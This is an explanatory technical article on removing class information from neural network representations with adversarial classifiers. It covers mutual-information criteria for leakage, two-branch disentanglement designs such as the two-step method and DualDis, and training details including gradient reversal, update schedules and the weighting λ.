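# Removing class information from a learned representation with an adversarial classifier, and checking that it is gone

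## What it means for a representation to carry no class information

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as an image or a sentence, and that later computations use in place of the input. Sometimes people want a representation that describes the input well but carries no information about one particular fact, such as whose face a photograph shows or the gender of a job applicant. Researchers call this disentanglement, invariant representation learning or concept erasure, among other names. The fact to remove is usually given as a label that assigns each training example to one of a fixed set of classes.

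The simplest example is MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Two people's sevens have the same label but differ in slant, stroke thickness and size, and nobody could redraw an image without knowing these too. So one can split the description of an image into two parts: a class code, s, which should hold which digit it is, and a class-independent code, z, which should hold the slant, thickness and size but nothing about which digit it is. The name "class-independent" describes the aim. A given z may still contain information about the class, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in determining whether it does.

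An encoder network turns an input into a code, which is a vector of numbers. A decoder network turns s and z back into an image and is trained to make that image close to the original. A classifier network takes an image or a code and outputs one probability per class. Its final step, the softmax, exponentiates a raw score for each class and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

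In *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017) built such a system for MNIST, with 16 numbers in each code, and then swapped codes between images. Given the s of an upright three and the z of a slanted seven, the decoder should draw a slanted three. They judged from the resulting images that style was well separated from the digit, but noted that visual measures of this kind are subjective. A firmer standard requires defining "no information".

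### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Suppose there are 100 images, 75 of ones and 25 of sevens, and z records only whether the stroke is thin or thick.

| Value of z | Ones | Sevens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Thick | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Entropy measures how uncertain the label y is before anyone looks at z. It is H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the share of class y in the data. Here the two shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.811 bits. Two equally common classes would give 1 bit, and a single class would give 0.

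Cross-entropy scores a classifier by averaging, over all examples, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Lower is better. If a classifier ignores z and gives the same output every time, it scores best by outputting the class frequencies. Here those are 75% "one" and 25% "seven", which gives a score of 0.811 bits, equal to the entropy of the labels. Always outputting 50/50 scores 1 bit, and always outputting 90/10 scores 0.944 bits.

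A classifier that uses z can do better. Its best output is 90/10 for thin strokes and 60/40 for thick ones, which gives an average loss of 0.469 bits on the thin half of the data and 0.971 bits on the thick half. The average of the two, about 0.720 bits, is the conditional entropy H(y|z), the uncertainty about y that remains once z is known. Shannon showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that knowing one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent.

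Mutual information is the size of the drop:

I(z;y) = H(y) − H(y|z) ≈ 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

So knowing this z removes about 11% of the uncertainty about the label. Label information that remains in z is called leakage.

Accuracy misses it completely. The chance level is the best accuracy possible without looking at z, which is the share of the largest class, here 75%. Now let a classifier look at z. For a thin stroke the best guess is "one". For a thick stroke the best guess is still "one", because 30 of the 50 thick images are ones. Accuracy stays at exactly 75%. No classifier of any kind can beat the chance level on this z, and yet z carries information about the class. (With ten equally common digits the chance level would be 10%, but the same thing can happen.)

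### Independence

The standard that z has to meet is statistical independence from the label. There are three equivalent ways to state it:

- p(z|y) is the same for every class y. The codes of ones and the codes of sevens follow one and the same distribution.
- p(y|z) = p(y) for every z that occurs. Whatever the code, the probabilities of the classes equal the class frequencies.
- I(z;y) = 0.

Bayes' rule, p(y|z) = p(z|y) p(y) / p(z), connects the first two. If p(z|y) does not vary with the class, it equals p(z), so the two cancel and p(y|z) = p(y). The same step works in reverse. Mutual information is the average, over all codes, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|z) and p(y), which measures how far one distribution is from the other. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the average is zero only if p(y|z) matches the class frequencies everywhere.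 In the table above, independence would require three ones for every seven in both rows.

Papers start from different statements of this condition. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) requires the class-conditional distributions to coincide and then derives zero mutual information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury et al., 2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information, and *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) requires the same of its "content" code, which corresponds to z. The statement about p(y|z) is the convenient one for adversarial training, because the classifier's output is an estimate of p(y|z).

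### Weaker conditions that look like independence

A representation z is independent of the class when no classifier, however large and however long its training, can get a lower cross-entropy from z than the class frequencies give without it. The failure of one particular classifier is often accepted as a substitute, but it is weaker evidence. Gabbay and Hoshen point out that if z holds no class information, a classifier's accuracy cannot exceed chance. Chance accuracy, however, does not prove that z holds no class information. A classifier can fail because it is too small or because its training stopped too early, and the thin-and-thick example shows that even an ideal classifier can have chance accuracy on a code that leaks class information. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, call a representation invariant when a classifier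 trained on it cannot tell two sources of data apart, and they look for a representation on which the *best* such classifier does poorly.

A somewhat broader condition is that no linear classifier succeeds. Linear classifiers compute their scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the code. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every class has the same average code, no linear predictor improves on a constant one under any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. But classes with the same average code can still have different distributions. Suppose z has two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their signs always agree for ones and always differ for sevens. The average code is (0, 0) for both classes, so no linear predictor improves on a constant one, but the product of the two numbers identifies the class without error. Schmidhuber (1992)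 used this "exclusive or" pattern in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* to explain why his predictors needed hidden layers. Methods that remove only what a linear classifier can find therefore offer no protection against a non-linear one, a limitation that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

Plots are even weaker evidence. A scatter plot of a 16-number code shows only two of its dimensions, or a compression of all sixteen into two. In the exclusive-or example, a plot of either number alone looks identical for the two classes. In the thin-and-thick example, the ones and the sevens land on the same two points in different proportions, but overlapping dots hide the difference.

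A code can form clusters without leaking class information. Hadad and colleagues drew a synthetic set of twenty equally likely images, each showing a grey rectangle in one of ten positions on a white or black background. The position was the label. One of the numbers in their z formed two well-separated peaks. A classifier could recover the background perfectly from z, but its accuracy on the position was close to random. The two peaks corresponded to the two backgrounds, which z was supposed to encode.

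### Why independence is not enough

An encoder that outputs the same code for every image satisfies all three statements of independence. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, call this the "trivial solution", and Chowdhury and colleagues note that random noise satisfies them equally well. Both codes are useless, so z must also keep the rest of the information in the input. The usual way to enforce this is to require a decoder to rebuild the input from z and the class.

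Chowdhury and colleagues give an upper limit on how much information z can keep about the input x. If z is independent of the label y, then I(z;x) ≤ H(x|y), so the code can hold at most the uncertainty about the input that remains once the label is known. In the rectangle example, the twenty equally likely images have an entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. The position accounts for log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which leaves one bit for the background colour. A perfect z holds only that bit.

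Simai and colleagues prove a companion result, that z reaches the upper limit if it is independent of the label and a decoder can rebuild the input exactly from z and the label. Their proof assumes that each input is generated from its class and a remainder that is independent of the class. Real data may not satisfy this assumption. For example, if the sevens in a collection lean more than the ones, slant is a clue to the digit, and no z can keep all of the slant while carrying no information about the digit.

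### What such codes are for

Swapping also works on data other than digits. If z carries no class information, a program can change an image's class and keep its style, or keep the class and use a different style. Simai and colleagues list earlier systems that did this for images, voices, music and text. Swapping can also produce training data. *Improving CNN Training using Disentanglement for Liver Lesion Classification in CT* (2018) describes a system that splits scans of liver lesions into a class code and a remainder, then uses these to synthesise new labelled examples for a classifier.

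Hiding identity is a different kind of use because it depends on what z leaves out. Edwards and Storkey removed surnames printed on images of faces, training their network on one set of images with surnames and another without, with no image appearing in both. They also worked on fairness, using census records of about 45,000 people to learn representations intended to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year without depending on gender.

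The class to remove can also be a nuisance factor, a feature of the data that interferes with the real task. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) aims to train a classifier on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, so that it works on another, such as photographs. The class to remove is then the source of the image, called its domain.

### Where the idea came from

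The idea of training one network to predict something from a code, and another to make that prediction fail, goes back to Schmidhuber, who published it in a 1992 journal article and a longer 1991 version. He called the principle predictability minimisation. Each unit of the code had its own predictor, which was trained to predict that unit's value from all the other units, while the units were trained to make the predictions fail. The goal was a code whose parts are independent of one another. The method used no labels, and he tested it only on small illustrative problems.

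The use of a label came from domain adaptation, where the label is the domain an example comes from. In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) added a training penalty that pulled two domains together. Ganin and Lempitsky described this penalty as a rough version of what they wanted, because it measured only the distance between the two domains' averages. They instead trained a classifier to tell the domains apart while training the encoder to raise the classifier's loss, using ordinary gradient training for both. Ganin and colleagues (2015) gave a longer treatment in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. The same year, Tzeng and colleagues replaced their earlier penalty with one that also relied on a trained domain classifier.

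Ganin's work inspired Edwards and Storkey, who credited Schmidhuber with the adversarial approach. They replaced the domain with a sensitive attribute and added a decoder so that the code would keep the rest of the information in the input.

Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, split the representation into two codes, a "specified" part, s, and an "unspecified" part, z, and showed that they could swap the styles of digits. Their adversary did not look at z. It tried to tell images that the decoder had made from swapped codes from real members of the class. To check z, they trained a small classifier on it afterwards. On photographs of toys in five categories, its test error was 79.9%, against 80.0% for random guessing and 13.5% for the same test on s. The result for z is close to chance, but it is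 the error rate of one two-layer network, and an error rate can stay at chance while the mutual information between z and the class is above zero. A year later, Hadad and colleagues kept the two codes but had the adversary try to read the label from z itself.

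## Splitting the representation into a class-dependent and a class-independent branch

An adversary that reads z can remove class information from z, but other parts of the system have to put that information into s and make z useful. In *A Two-Step Disentanglement Method*, Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2018) first learn s using only the labels and freeze it. They then train z to supply the information the decoder still needs, while the adversary keeps class information out of z. This paper is the final version of the work and was published with its code.

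### The two steps

The first step is ordinary classification. For MNIST, the encoder for s has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a last layer that outputs s. A small classifier reads s and predicts the digit. Hadad and colleagues train the two networks together to lower the classifier's cross-entropy, then freeze the encoder, so each image keeps the same s from then on.

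Step two adds an encoder for z, a decoder and the adversary, and repeats the following cycle:

1. The frozen encoder computes s for a batch of images, and the new encoder computes z.
2. The decoder rebuilds each image from s and z. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, is the mean squared difference between the rebuilt image and the original.
3. The adversary predicts the label from z. Its cross-entropy is L_adv.
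4. One update changes the z encoder and the decoder to lower L_rec − λL_adv, where λ is a positive number that sets how much the adversary's loss counts.
5. Three more batches update the adversary alone, to lower L_adv.

The adversary trains on three batches for every one the encoder trains on, because z keeps changing and Hadad and colleagues found that the adversary needed more steps to converge. They chose λ separately for each data set after a few trials on validation data.

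Each loss affects different parts of the system. The classification loss affects only s. It preserves whatever distinguishes the digits, and neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for recording slant or thickness. The reconstruction loss affects the decoder and z. Since s can no longer change, any information about slant that s lacks has to come through z. The adversary's weights are trained to lower the adversary's loss, and the z encoder's weights are trained to raise it. This loss does not affect the decoder, because the adversary does not take the decoder's output as input.

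### How s can absorb everything

It would be simpler to train all the networks at once. Hadad and colleagues warn that this could put all the information into s and leave z with none. Writing the losses as one sum shows why. Joint training would minimise

L_cls(s) + L_rec(s, z) − λL_adv(z),

where L_cls is the classification loss from step one. Suppose s becomes a complete description of the image, slant included, and z becomes the same vector for every input. The classifier can still read the digit from s, so L_cls is low. The decoder can rebuild the image from s alone, so L_rec is low too. A constant z also pushes the adversary's loss up to the entropy of the labels, the highest that an encoder can force on an adversary that always plays its best response. No term remains that would pull the slant back into z.

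Storing the digit in s and the style in z, as intended, scores no better on this sum than leaving z empty. An empty z is probably also easier to reach, since making z constant immediately prevents the adversary from predicting the class from it. Edwards and Storkey warned of this trivial solution, also known as collapse, and no test for leakage would detect it.

Freezing s discourages z from collapsing to a constant. If s holds only the digit and z is constant, the decoder can do no better for a seven than draw the average of all sevens, so L_rec stays high until z starts to carry style. But with a large enough λ, raising the adversary's loss can outweigh a sharper picture, and z may collapse anyway. Freezing also helps only if step one left the style out of s. Hadad and colleagues expect this because s has limited capacity and so leaves out most of what the classifier does not need. But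 on MNIST s has 16 numbers, a fair amount for a small picture of a digit, and z has no more than that for all of the style.

They argue against joint training but don't test it experimentally. Several other systems train everything together, and these need some other limit on s.

### A learned code or the label itself

The strictest way to limit s is to remove its encoder and give the decoder the label instead. Because s is then only the label, it cannot absorb any style. Fader Networks (Lample et al., 2017) work this way. Hadad and colleagues describe them as closely related to their own second step, with the labels in place of a trained classifier's code.

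*Adversarial Information Factorization* (Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues, 2017) comes close to this. Its system edits one yes-or-no attribute of a face, such as whether the person is smiling, which serves as the class. The encoder outputs z and a single number that predicts the label. To edit a face, a user replaces that number with 0 or 1 and runs the decoder. All the parts train jointly, but the label prediction cannot represent a whole face because it is only one number.

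Their experiments also show what happens to s when class information is left in z. All the test faces were smiling, and a separate classifier trained on real photographs judged the edited ones. Without the adversary, 18.8% of the faces came out not smiling when s was set to 0, and 81.3% came out smiling when it was set to 1. These figures add up to about 100%, as one would expect if s made no difference and the decoder drew the same face both times. With the adversary, the success rates were 81.3% and 100%. In a version with residual layers (connections that skip over parts of a network), the adversary raised the success rate for removing a smile from 28% to 98%. A z that still contains the smile therefore leaks class information and also makes s redundant, because the decoder can get the smile from z instead.

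One drawback of using the label as s is that it cannot represent a class that was absent from training. A label vector has one slot per training class, so a new person's face has no slot. A learned encoder can still compute an s for that face, and if the new s lies among codes the decoder was trained on, the decoder may produce a sensible image from it. Hadad and colleagues call this the main advantage of their design. They trained on 572 cartoon game characters and found that the separation carried over to 100 characters that were not in the training set.

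Hadad and colleagues needed a learned code for their stock-market data because every quarter in the test set was new. They gave each of the 136 quarters from 1976 to 2009 its own label, so that s would describe the state of the market and z the individual stock, and then tested on 2010 to 2016. But a learned code does not guarantee that the transfer to new classes will work. When they trained on photographs of 25 toys and tested on different toys, some of the rebuilt images contained mistakes, which they attributed to the large differences between the two sets.

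The other drawback concerns variation within a class. Robert, Thome and Cord (2019) argue in *DualDis* that a yes-or-no label is unlikely to capture everything about a pair of glasses, a hat or a facial expression. One bit in s can record that a person wears glasses, but not the shape of the frames. If z records the shape, it also reveals that the person wears glasses, which the adversary penalises. The shape then has no natural place in either code, and the decoder may have to draw generic glasses. A learned s can avoid this because it has room for the shape as well as the presence of glasses.

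### Cleaning z does not clean s

The capacity that makes a learned s useful also lets it encode style. The adversary in the two-step method takes only z as input, so nothing penalises s for encoding slant as well as the digit. When swapping, any of the first image's style that remains in s will appear in the new image, however little class information z contains.

Hadad and colleagues simulated stock returns in which each stock follows the market with its own strength, called beta. The label was the period, so s should have held the market's behaviour and z the beta. They compressed each code to two numbers and used a simple classifier to sort the stocks into four groups by beta. It was right 64% of the time from z and 33% from s. If the groups were equally large, guessing would give 25%, so s probably kept a little information about beta.

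In DualDis, Robert and colleagues put an adversary on each branch. One tries to predict the class from z, as before. The other tries to predict attributes from s, and the s encoder is trained to make it fail. With faces, the class is the person's identity, and the attributes include hairstyle, make-up and expression. Robert and colleagues also train ordinary classifiers to predict identity from s and attributes from z. The attribute classifier encourages z to keep attribute information, which discourages collapse. All of these parts are trained jointly.

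The DualDis paper compares its method with a version that had an adversary on z only and used no attribute labels. The table gives the accuracy of attribute predictions on three data sets: CelebA (celebrity faces, 40 attributes), Yale-B (faces lit from different directions, sorted into 14 groups) and NORB (toys, with camera position and lighting as the attributes).

| Data set | From s, adversary on z only | From s, adversary on both | From z, adversary on both |
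|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 90.4% | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Yale-B | 55.6% | 26.6% | 97.3% |
| NORB | 78.9% | 69.5% | 84.5% |

With an adversary on z only, s held a great deal of style information. On CelebA, attribute predictions from s were more accurate than those from z in the same model (90.4% against 83.6%), although the classifier on s had several layers and the one on z was linear. Images made by swapping codes also showed style in s, since the new face kept attributes of the person who supplied the identity.

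The second adversary clearly helped on Yale-B, where guessing among 14 equally common directions would be right about 7% of the time. The improvement on CelebA is harder to judge because many of its attributes are rare, so always giving the more common answer scores well. The 85.1% from s is also close to the 88.6% from z, the code that is supposed to hold the attributes. The comparison also favours DualDis somewhat, because its scores on s appear to come from the same adversary the encoder was trained against. For the simpler model, Robert and colleagues added a classifier that had no influence on the encoder.

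A second adversary needs a second set of labels, but Robert and colleagues were able to use only a small part of it. On CelebA, their overall score, an average of four measures, was 68.0 with all the attribute labels, 66.8 with 4% of them and 65.5 with 2%. The best alternative they tried scored 65.2.

Zheng and Sun (2018), in *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions*, constrain both codes with probability distributions of a fixed kind instead of attribute labels. Each class has its own bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for s, with a centre and spread learned from the labels. The reconstruction loss also trains the s encoder, but a penalty that grows as s moves away from its class centre limits how much s can hold about an individual image. When Zheng and Sun held z fixed and varied s within one person's distribution, the generated face gained a beard,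 developed wrinkles or lost its make-up. Varying z changed pose, expression and lighting. Whether a beard belongs to the person or to the style is partly a matter of definition, but an s that varies within a class holds more than the label. They list reducing the correlation between the two codes as future work.

For z they use an adversary (with a uniform target) and a second penalty. The z encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for each image, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and a standard Gaussian. This makes it easy to generate new images by drawing z from the standard Gaussian. The penalty also limits how much class information leaks into z. Averaged over the data, it is at least as large as the mutual information between z and the image, and z cannot hold more information about the label than it holds about the image, so a small penalty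 means little leakage. But a z that describes pose and lighting well may need dozens of bits, and the label takes up only 3.3 bits when there are ten equally common classes, so a z with enough capacity for pose and lighting can also have room for the label. The adversary is still needed because the second penalty penalizes all information in z, not class information specifically.

### When s leaves something out

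How much class information leaks into z depends partly on how much of it s holds. Suppose s lacks some class information that the decoder needs, and adding it to z would lower the reconstruction loss by a and the adversary's loss by b. The z encoder's total loss would then change by −a + λb, so training favours the leak whenever a is greater than λb. If s already holds the information, the decoder gains almost nothing from a second copy, so a is close to zero and even a small λ is enough to keep the information out of z.

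Training s by classification doesn't guarantee that it captures everything about the class. A network that has to tell 28 people apart might use only hair and face shape and never record the nose. This may do no harm for those 28 people, because the decoder can learn which nose goes with which s. The decoder has no such association for a new person, so it can draw the right nose only if z describes it. In that case z contains information that helps identify the person, and the adversary has not trained on that person.

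Robert and colleagues raise a related worry about a design called UAI, which has no adversary that predicts labels. Instead, it trains networks to predict each code from the other and trains the encoders to make those predictions fail. They point out that identity can stay in z if it is missing from s, since two codes can be unrelated to each other while both are related to the label. In their reimplementation, a classifier could predict the person's identity from z with 71.9% accuracy on Yale-B, compared with 7.5% when an adversary was trained on the labels. Their explanation does not quite fit this result, though, because a classifier could also predict identity from s, with 98.6% accuracy. The networks trained to predict one code from the other may have been too weak to find the information the codes shared.

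### The same design in recent systems

The two-branch design is still used, often for problems that have little to do with redrawing images. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to concept models, which first predict features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then classify the bird from those features. The branch s is a set of vectors, one per concept, and z should hold the rest, such as the background. An adversary is trained to predict the bird's species from z, and a decoder reconstructs the network's internal features instead of the image.

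Cai and colleagues focus on s because they had found that the concept vectors of an earlier model changed considerably when the same bird appeared against a different background. An adversary on z cannot fix that, since it only pushes species information out of z. So they also penalize statistical dependence between the two codes, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. If both z and s describe the background, the codes depend on each other and the penalty rises.

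*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses fairness and uses two labels, for example whether a person is smiling and the person's gender. Each label has its own code. As in DualDis, an adversary on each code learns to predict the other label, and the encoder learns to make both adversaries' predictions uncertain. The model also has a third code for what the two labels share and a fourth for everything else. The fourth code is the closest equivalent to z, but none of the model's four classifiers takes it as input, so no adversary keeps either label out of it.

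*AccLock* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies people from the faint vibration that each heartbeat causes in an earphone, so the class is the wearer's identity. A shared encoder outputs one vector, which the system splits in half. One half feeds a branch that identifies the wearer. The other feeds a branch with an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. A decoder rebuilds the signal from both branches, and a further loss term pushes the cosine similarity of the two codes towards zero, which would put them at right angles. The useful output here is s, the code from the identity branch, which the earphone uses to check who is wearing it. The other code, z, is there to hold whatever heartbeats have in common.

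Wang and colleagues write that the reversal layer "guarantees" that training penalises all identity information in z, and that the right-angle term "ensures" that the codes are independent. They claim less for the initial cut, which they say guarantees nothing, and expect the separation to emerge in training.

Neither of the strong statements holds in general. An adversary can only penalise the information it detects. Vectors at right angles can also be dependent. For example, if s is (a, 0) and z is (0, a), they are always at right angles, yet each completely determines the other. The losses also allow the failure that Hadad and colleagues feared. If s had enough capacity to describe the whole signal, pairing it with a constant z at right angles to it would satisfy all four terms.

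AccLock works well as an authentication system. In tests on 33 people, each tested with a model not trained on their data, it accepted the wrong person 3.13% of the time and rejected the right person 2.99% of the time. Both rates rose when Wang and colleagues removed the orthogonality term or the decoder. These results show that s is useful for telling people apart, but they provide little evidence about what z contains. None of the five ablations removed only the adversary.

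Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, split the representation using a single direction. They study vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that are not there. They take the vector x of internal activations at one layer and learn a unit vector v. The part of x along v, (xᵀv)v, serves as s, and the remainder, x − (xᵀv)v, serves as z. The label is whether the model answered correctly, which they treat as a stand-in for hallucination. A classifier predicts this label from s, and an adversary predicts it from z. They train v to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. The method needs no decoder because s and z always add up to x.

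The codes are at right angles by construction, but Cheng and colleagues note that this alone does not separate their meanings. They also write that the adversarial training "does not guarantee full statistical independence" between the remainder and the label. This caveat is accurate because training can adjust only one direction. If two directions both carry information about whether the answer was correct, removing one leaves the other, however good the adversary is. Steering the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, with v raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 90.9% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture. That gain is evidence that v is useful, but the remainder could still contain much of the label information.

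## Training the encoder against an adversarial classifier

During training, the adversary's loss is the only signal the z encoder receives about how much class information remains in z. Whether the method works therefore depends on how closely that loss follows the mutual information between z and the label.

### What the adversary's loss measures

Let q(y|z) be the probability that the adversary gives to label y after reading z, and let p(y|z) be the true probability. The adversary's loss, L_adv, is the average of −log q(y|z) over the data. Adding and subtracting log p(y|z) inside the average splits the loss into two parts:

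L_adv = H(y|z) + D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z), averaged over all codes. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. The best possible adversary therefore has a loss of H(y|z), which equals H(y) − I(z;y).

H(y) depends only on how common each label is, so the encoder cannot change it. Against the best possible adversary, the encoder can raise the loss only by lowering I(z;y), and the loss reaches its maximum of H(y) only when z is independent of the label. So if the adversary always played its best response, an encoder that raised the loss to H(y) would have removed all label information. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) derive the same result in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*. They add that with two equally common classes, I(z;y) equals the Jensen–Shannon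 divergence between the two classes' code distributions, which measures how far apart those distributions are.

Real adversaries fall short of the best response. Rearranging the equation gives

I(z;y) = H(y) − L_adv + D ≥ H(y) − L_adv.

*Stabilizing Subject Transfer in EEG Classification with Divergence Estimation* (Smedemark-Margulies, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that H(y) minus the loss is only a lower bound on the leakage, and that an encoder that raises the loss lowers this bound. The bound is close to the true value if the adversary is flexible enough and has trained to convergence. Otherwise, the encoder can also raise the loss by increasing D, which makes the adversary's predictions worse without removing anything from z, so a higher loss does not show whether the encoder has removed class information.

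In the earlier example of thin and thick strokes, the label entropy is 0.811 bits and the leakage is 0.091 bits. Suppose a half-trained adversary outputs 80/20 for thin strokes and 70/30 for thick ones, where the correct probabilities are 90/10 and 60/40. Its loss is 0.763 bits, so the lower bound on leakage is 0.049 bits, about half the true value.

Now suppose the adversary is perfect, but the encoder then swaps the codes for thin and thick strokes. The leakage is still 0.091 bits, since anyone who knows about the swap can read the codes as well as before. But until the adversary relearns them, its loss is 1.108 bits, far above the entropy of the labels. The bound is then −0.297 bits, which is uninformative because leakage can't be negative. By this measure, the encoder has done better than one that removed the label completely.

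Most practical advice on training these systems is about keeping D small, so that the encoder gains little from such a swap.

### The training loop

The following pseudocode assumes a frozen encoder for s, as in the two-step method of Hadad and colleagues.

```
# Warm-up
repeat W times:
    take a batch of inputs x with labels y
    z = encode_z(x)
    update the adversary to lower L_adv(z, y)

# Main training
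repeat until the validation losses settle:

    repeat k times:
        take a new batch x, y
        z = encode_z(x)                  # encoder held fixed
        update the adversary to lower L_adv(z, y)

    take a new batch x, y
    s = encode_s(x)                      # frozen throughout
    z = encode_z(x)
    x_rebuilt = decode(s, z)
    update encode_z and decode           # adversary held fixed
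        to lower L_rec(x, x_rebuilt) - λ * L_adv(z, y)
```

In the last step the adversary's weights stay fixed, but the gradient still passes through the adversary to the encoder. It measures how a small change in each number of z would change the adversary's loss.

The adversary needs a separate update because it is trained to lower L_adv, while the encoder is trained to raise it. If one update changed every network to lower L_rec − λL_adv, the adversary would learn to predict badly. Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, warn that the adversary could then make the same prediction for every input, and nothing would push the encoder to remove class information.

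The warm-up gives the encoder a useful adversary from the start. The gradient from an untrained adversary pushes the encoder to confuse a random function, which has little to do with the label. Pittaluga and colleagues train the adversary for 5,000 iterations against a randomly initialised encoder. *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks* (Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues, 2018) first trains the encoder on its useful task alone, then freezes it and trains the adversary on its codes, and only then trains the two against each other. In a system with a decoder, the equivalent would be to train for reconstruction first. Neither paper reports what happens without a warm-up.

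### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky's method trains the encoder and the adversary in a single pass. It places a gradient reversal layer, R, between them. When the network computes its output, R passes the code on unchanged. When the gradient comes back, R multiplies it by −λ:

R(z) = z on the forward pass, and dR/dz = −λI on the backward pass,

where I is the identity matrix. No ordinary function has this pair of properties, so R is a programming device. With R in place, a standard optimiser can minimise the single sum L_rec + L_adv(R(z)). At a learning rate of η, the adversary's weights θ_a and the encoder's weights θ_z change as follows:

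- θ_a ← θ_a − η ∂L_adv/∂θ_a
- θ_z ← θ_z − η (∂L_rec/∂θ_z − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_z)

Each step updates the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise it, as in the loop above. Because λ acts inside the layer, it affects only the encoder. If λ multiplied L_adv in the sum instead, a small λ would also slow the adversary's learning. Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ gradually from 0 to 1 during training, which has a similar effect to a warm-up.

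Gradient reversal is easy to add to an existing network and needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch. But the adversary and the encoder each take exactly one step per batch, and both steps start from the old weights. The adversary can't adapt to the encoder's update before the encoder changes again, unless the adversary has a higher learning rate or gets extra updates.

### Alternating or simultaneous updates

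Feutry and colleagues compared the two schedules on Pen-digits, a collection of digits that 30 people wrote with a digital pen. The label to remove was the writer's identity. In place of a decoder, their system has a second classifier that predicts the digit from the code, and the encoder is trained so that this classifier succeeds and the adversary fails. In the alternating schedule, the two classifiers trained on the whole training set while the encoder stayed fixed, and then the encoder trained while they stayed fixed. In the simultaneous schedule, all three networks changed at every step.

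They trained networks with many values of λ and plotted accuracy on the digit against accuracy on the writer. The alternating schedule gave a range of compromises between the two. Simultaneous training gave only two extremes, in which the code either still identified the writer fairly well or had lost much of the information about the digit as well as the writer. Over a wide range of λ, chance determined which extreme a network reached.

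A small example shows why simultaneous steps are less stable than alternating ones. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the code is a single number, +e for one class and −e for the other. The adversary multiplies the code by a weight, a, and turns the result into a probability. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−ae)), and the solution of the game is e = 0 and a = 0, where the code carries no class information and the adversary gives each class a probability of 1/2. Near that point, one step of size η changes a by about ηe/2 and e by about −ηa/2. If the steps are simultaneous, both use the old values, and a² + e² grows by a factor of 1 + η²/4 each time, so the pair moves further from the solution. If the steps alternate, the encoder's step uses the adversary's new weight, and the pair circles the solution at a bounded distance. As it circles, e repeatedly changes sign, so the two classes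 swap codes and the adversary has to relearn which code belongs to which class.

In this example, alternating prevents the outward spiral but does not make the pair converge. The example also does not explain why Feutry and colleagues' networks ended at two extremes. Their explanation is that classifiers that keep up with the encoder give it more useful gradients. Since their alternating schedule gave the classifiers a long time to adapt, the benefit may have come as much from the extra time as from the alternation. The comparison also used only one small data set.

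There is less evidence for any particular ratio of updates. Hadad and colleagues do not report comparing their three-to-one ratio with any other. They trained the encoder and decoder with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the adversary with plain stochastic gradient descent, both at a learning rate of 0.001. Plain gradient descent usually takes smaller steps than Adam at the same learning rate, so some of the adversary's extra batches may have compensated for its slower optimiser. Someone who uses Adam for both has no particular reason to copy the three-to-one ratio.

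Slowing the encoder down also helps the adversary keep up. Feutry and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the encoder than for the classifiers when they compared the schedules. Pittaluga and colleagues started both networks at a learning rate of 0.0001 and kept the adversary's rate constant, but multiplied the encoder's by about 0.56 every 200,000 iterations. By the end of training, after 860,000 iterations, the encoder's rate was a tenth of the adversary's. They write that this had a significant effect on how well the label stayed hidden from classifiers trained after the encoder was frozen, but they give no figures for a constant encoder rate. In theory, the slower the encoder changes, the closer the adversary can stay to its best response, and the smaller D becomes.

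### Choosing λ

The right λ depends on the scale of the reconstruction loss. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, summing the squared errors instead of averaging them makes L_rec 784 times larger, and λ has to grow by the same factor to have the same effect. A λ value from one paper is therefore of little use in another system.

The effect of λ can also be abrupt. Under the trade-off between reconstruction and leakage described in the previous section, each piece of class information has its own threshold for λ, below which removing any of it does not lower the encoder's loss.

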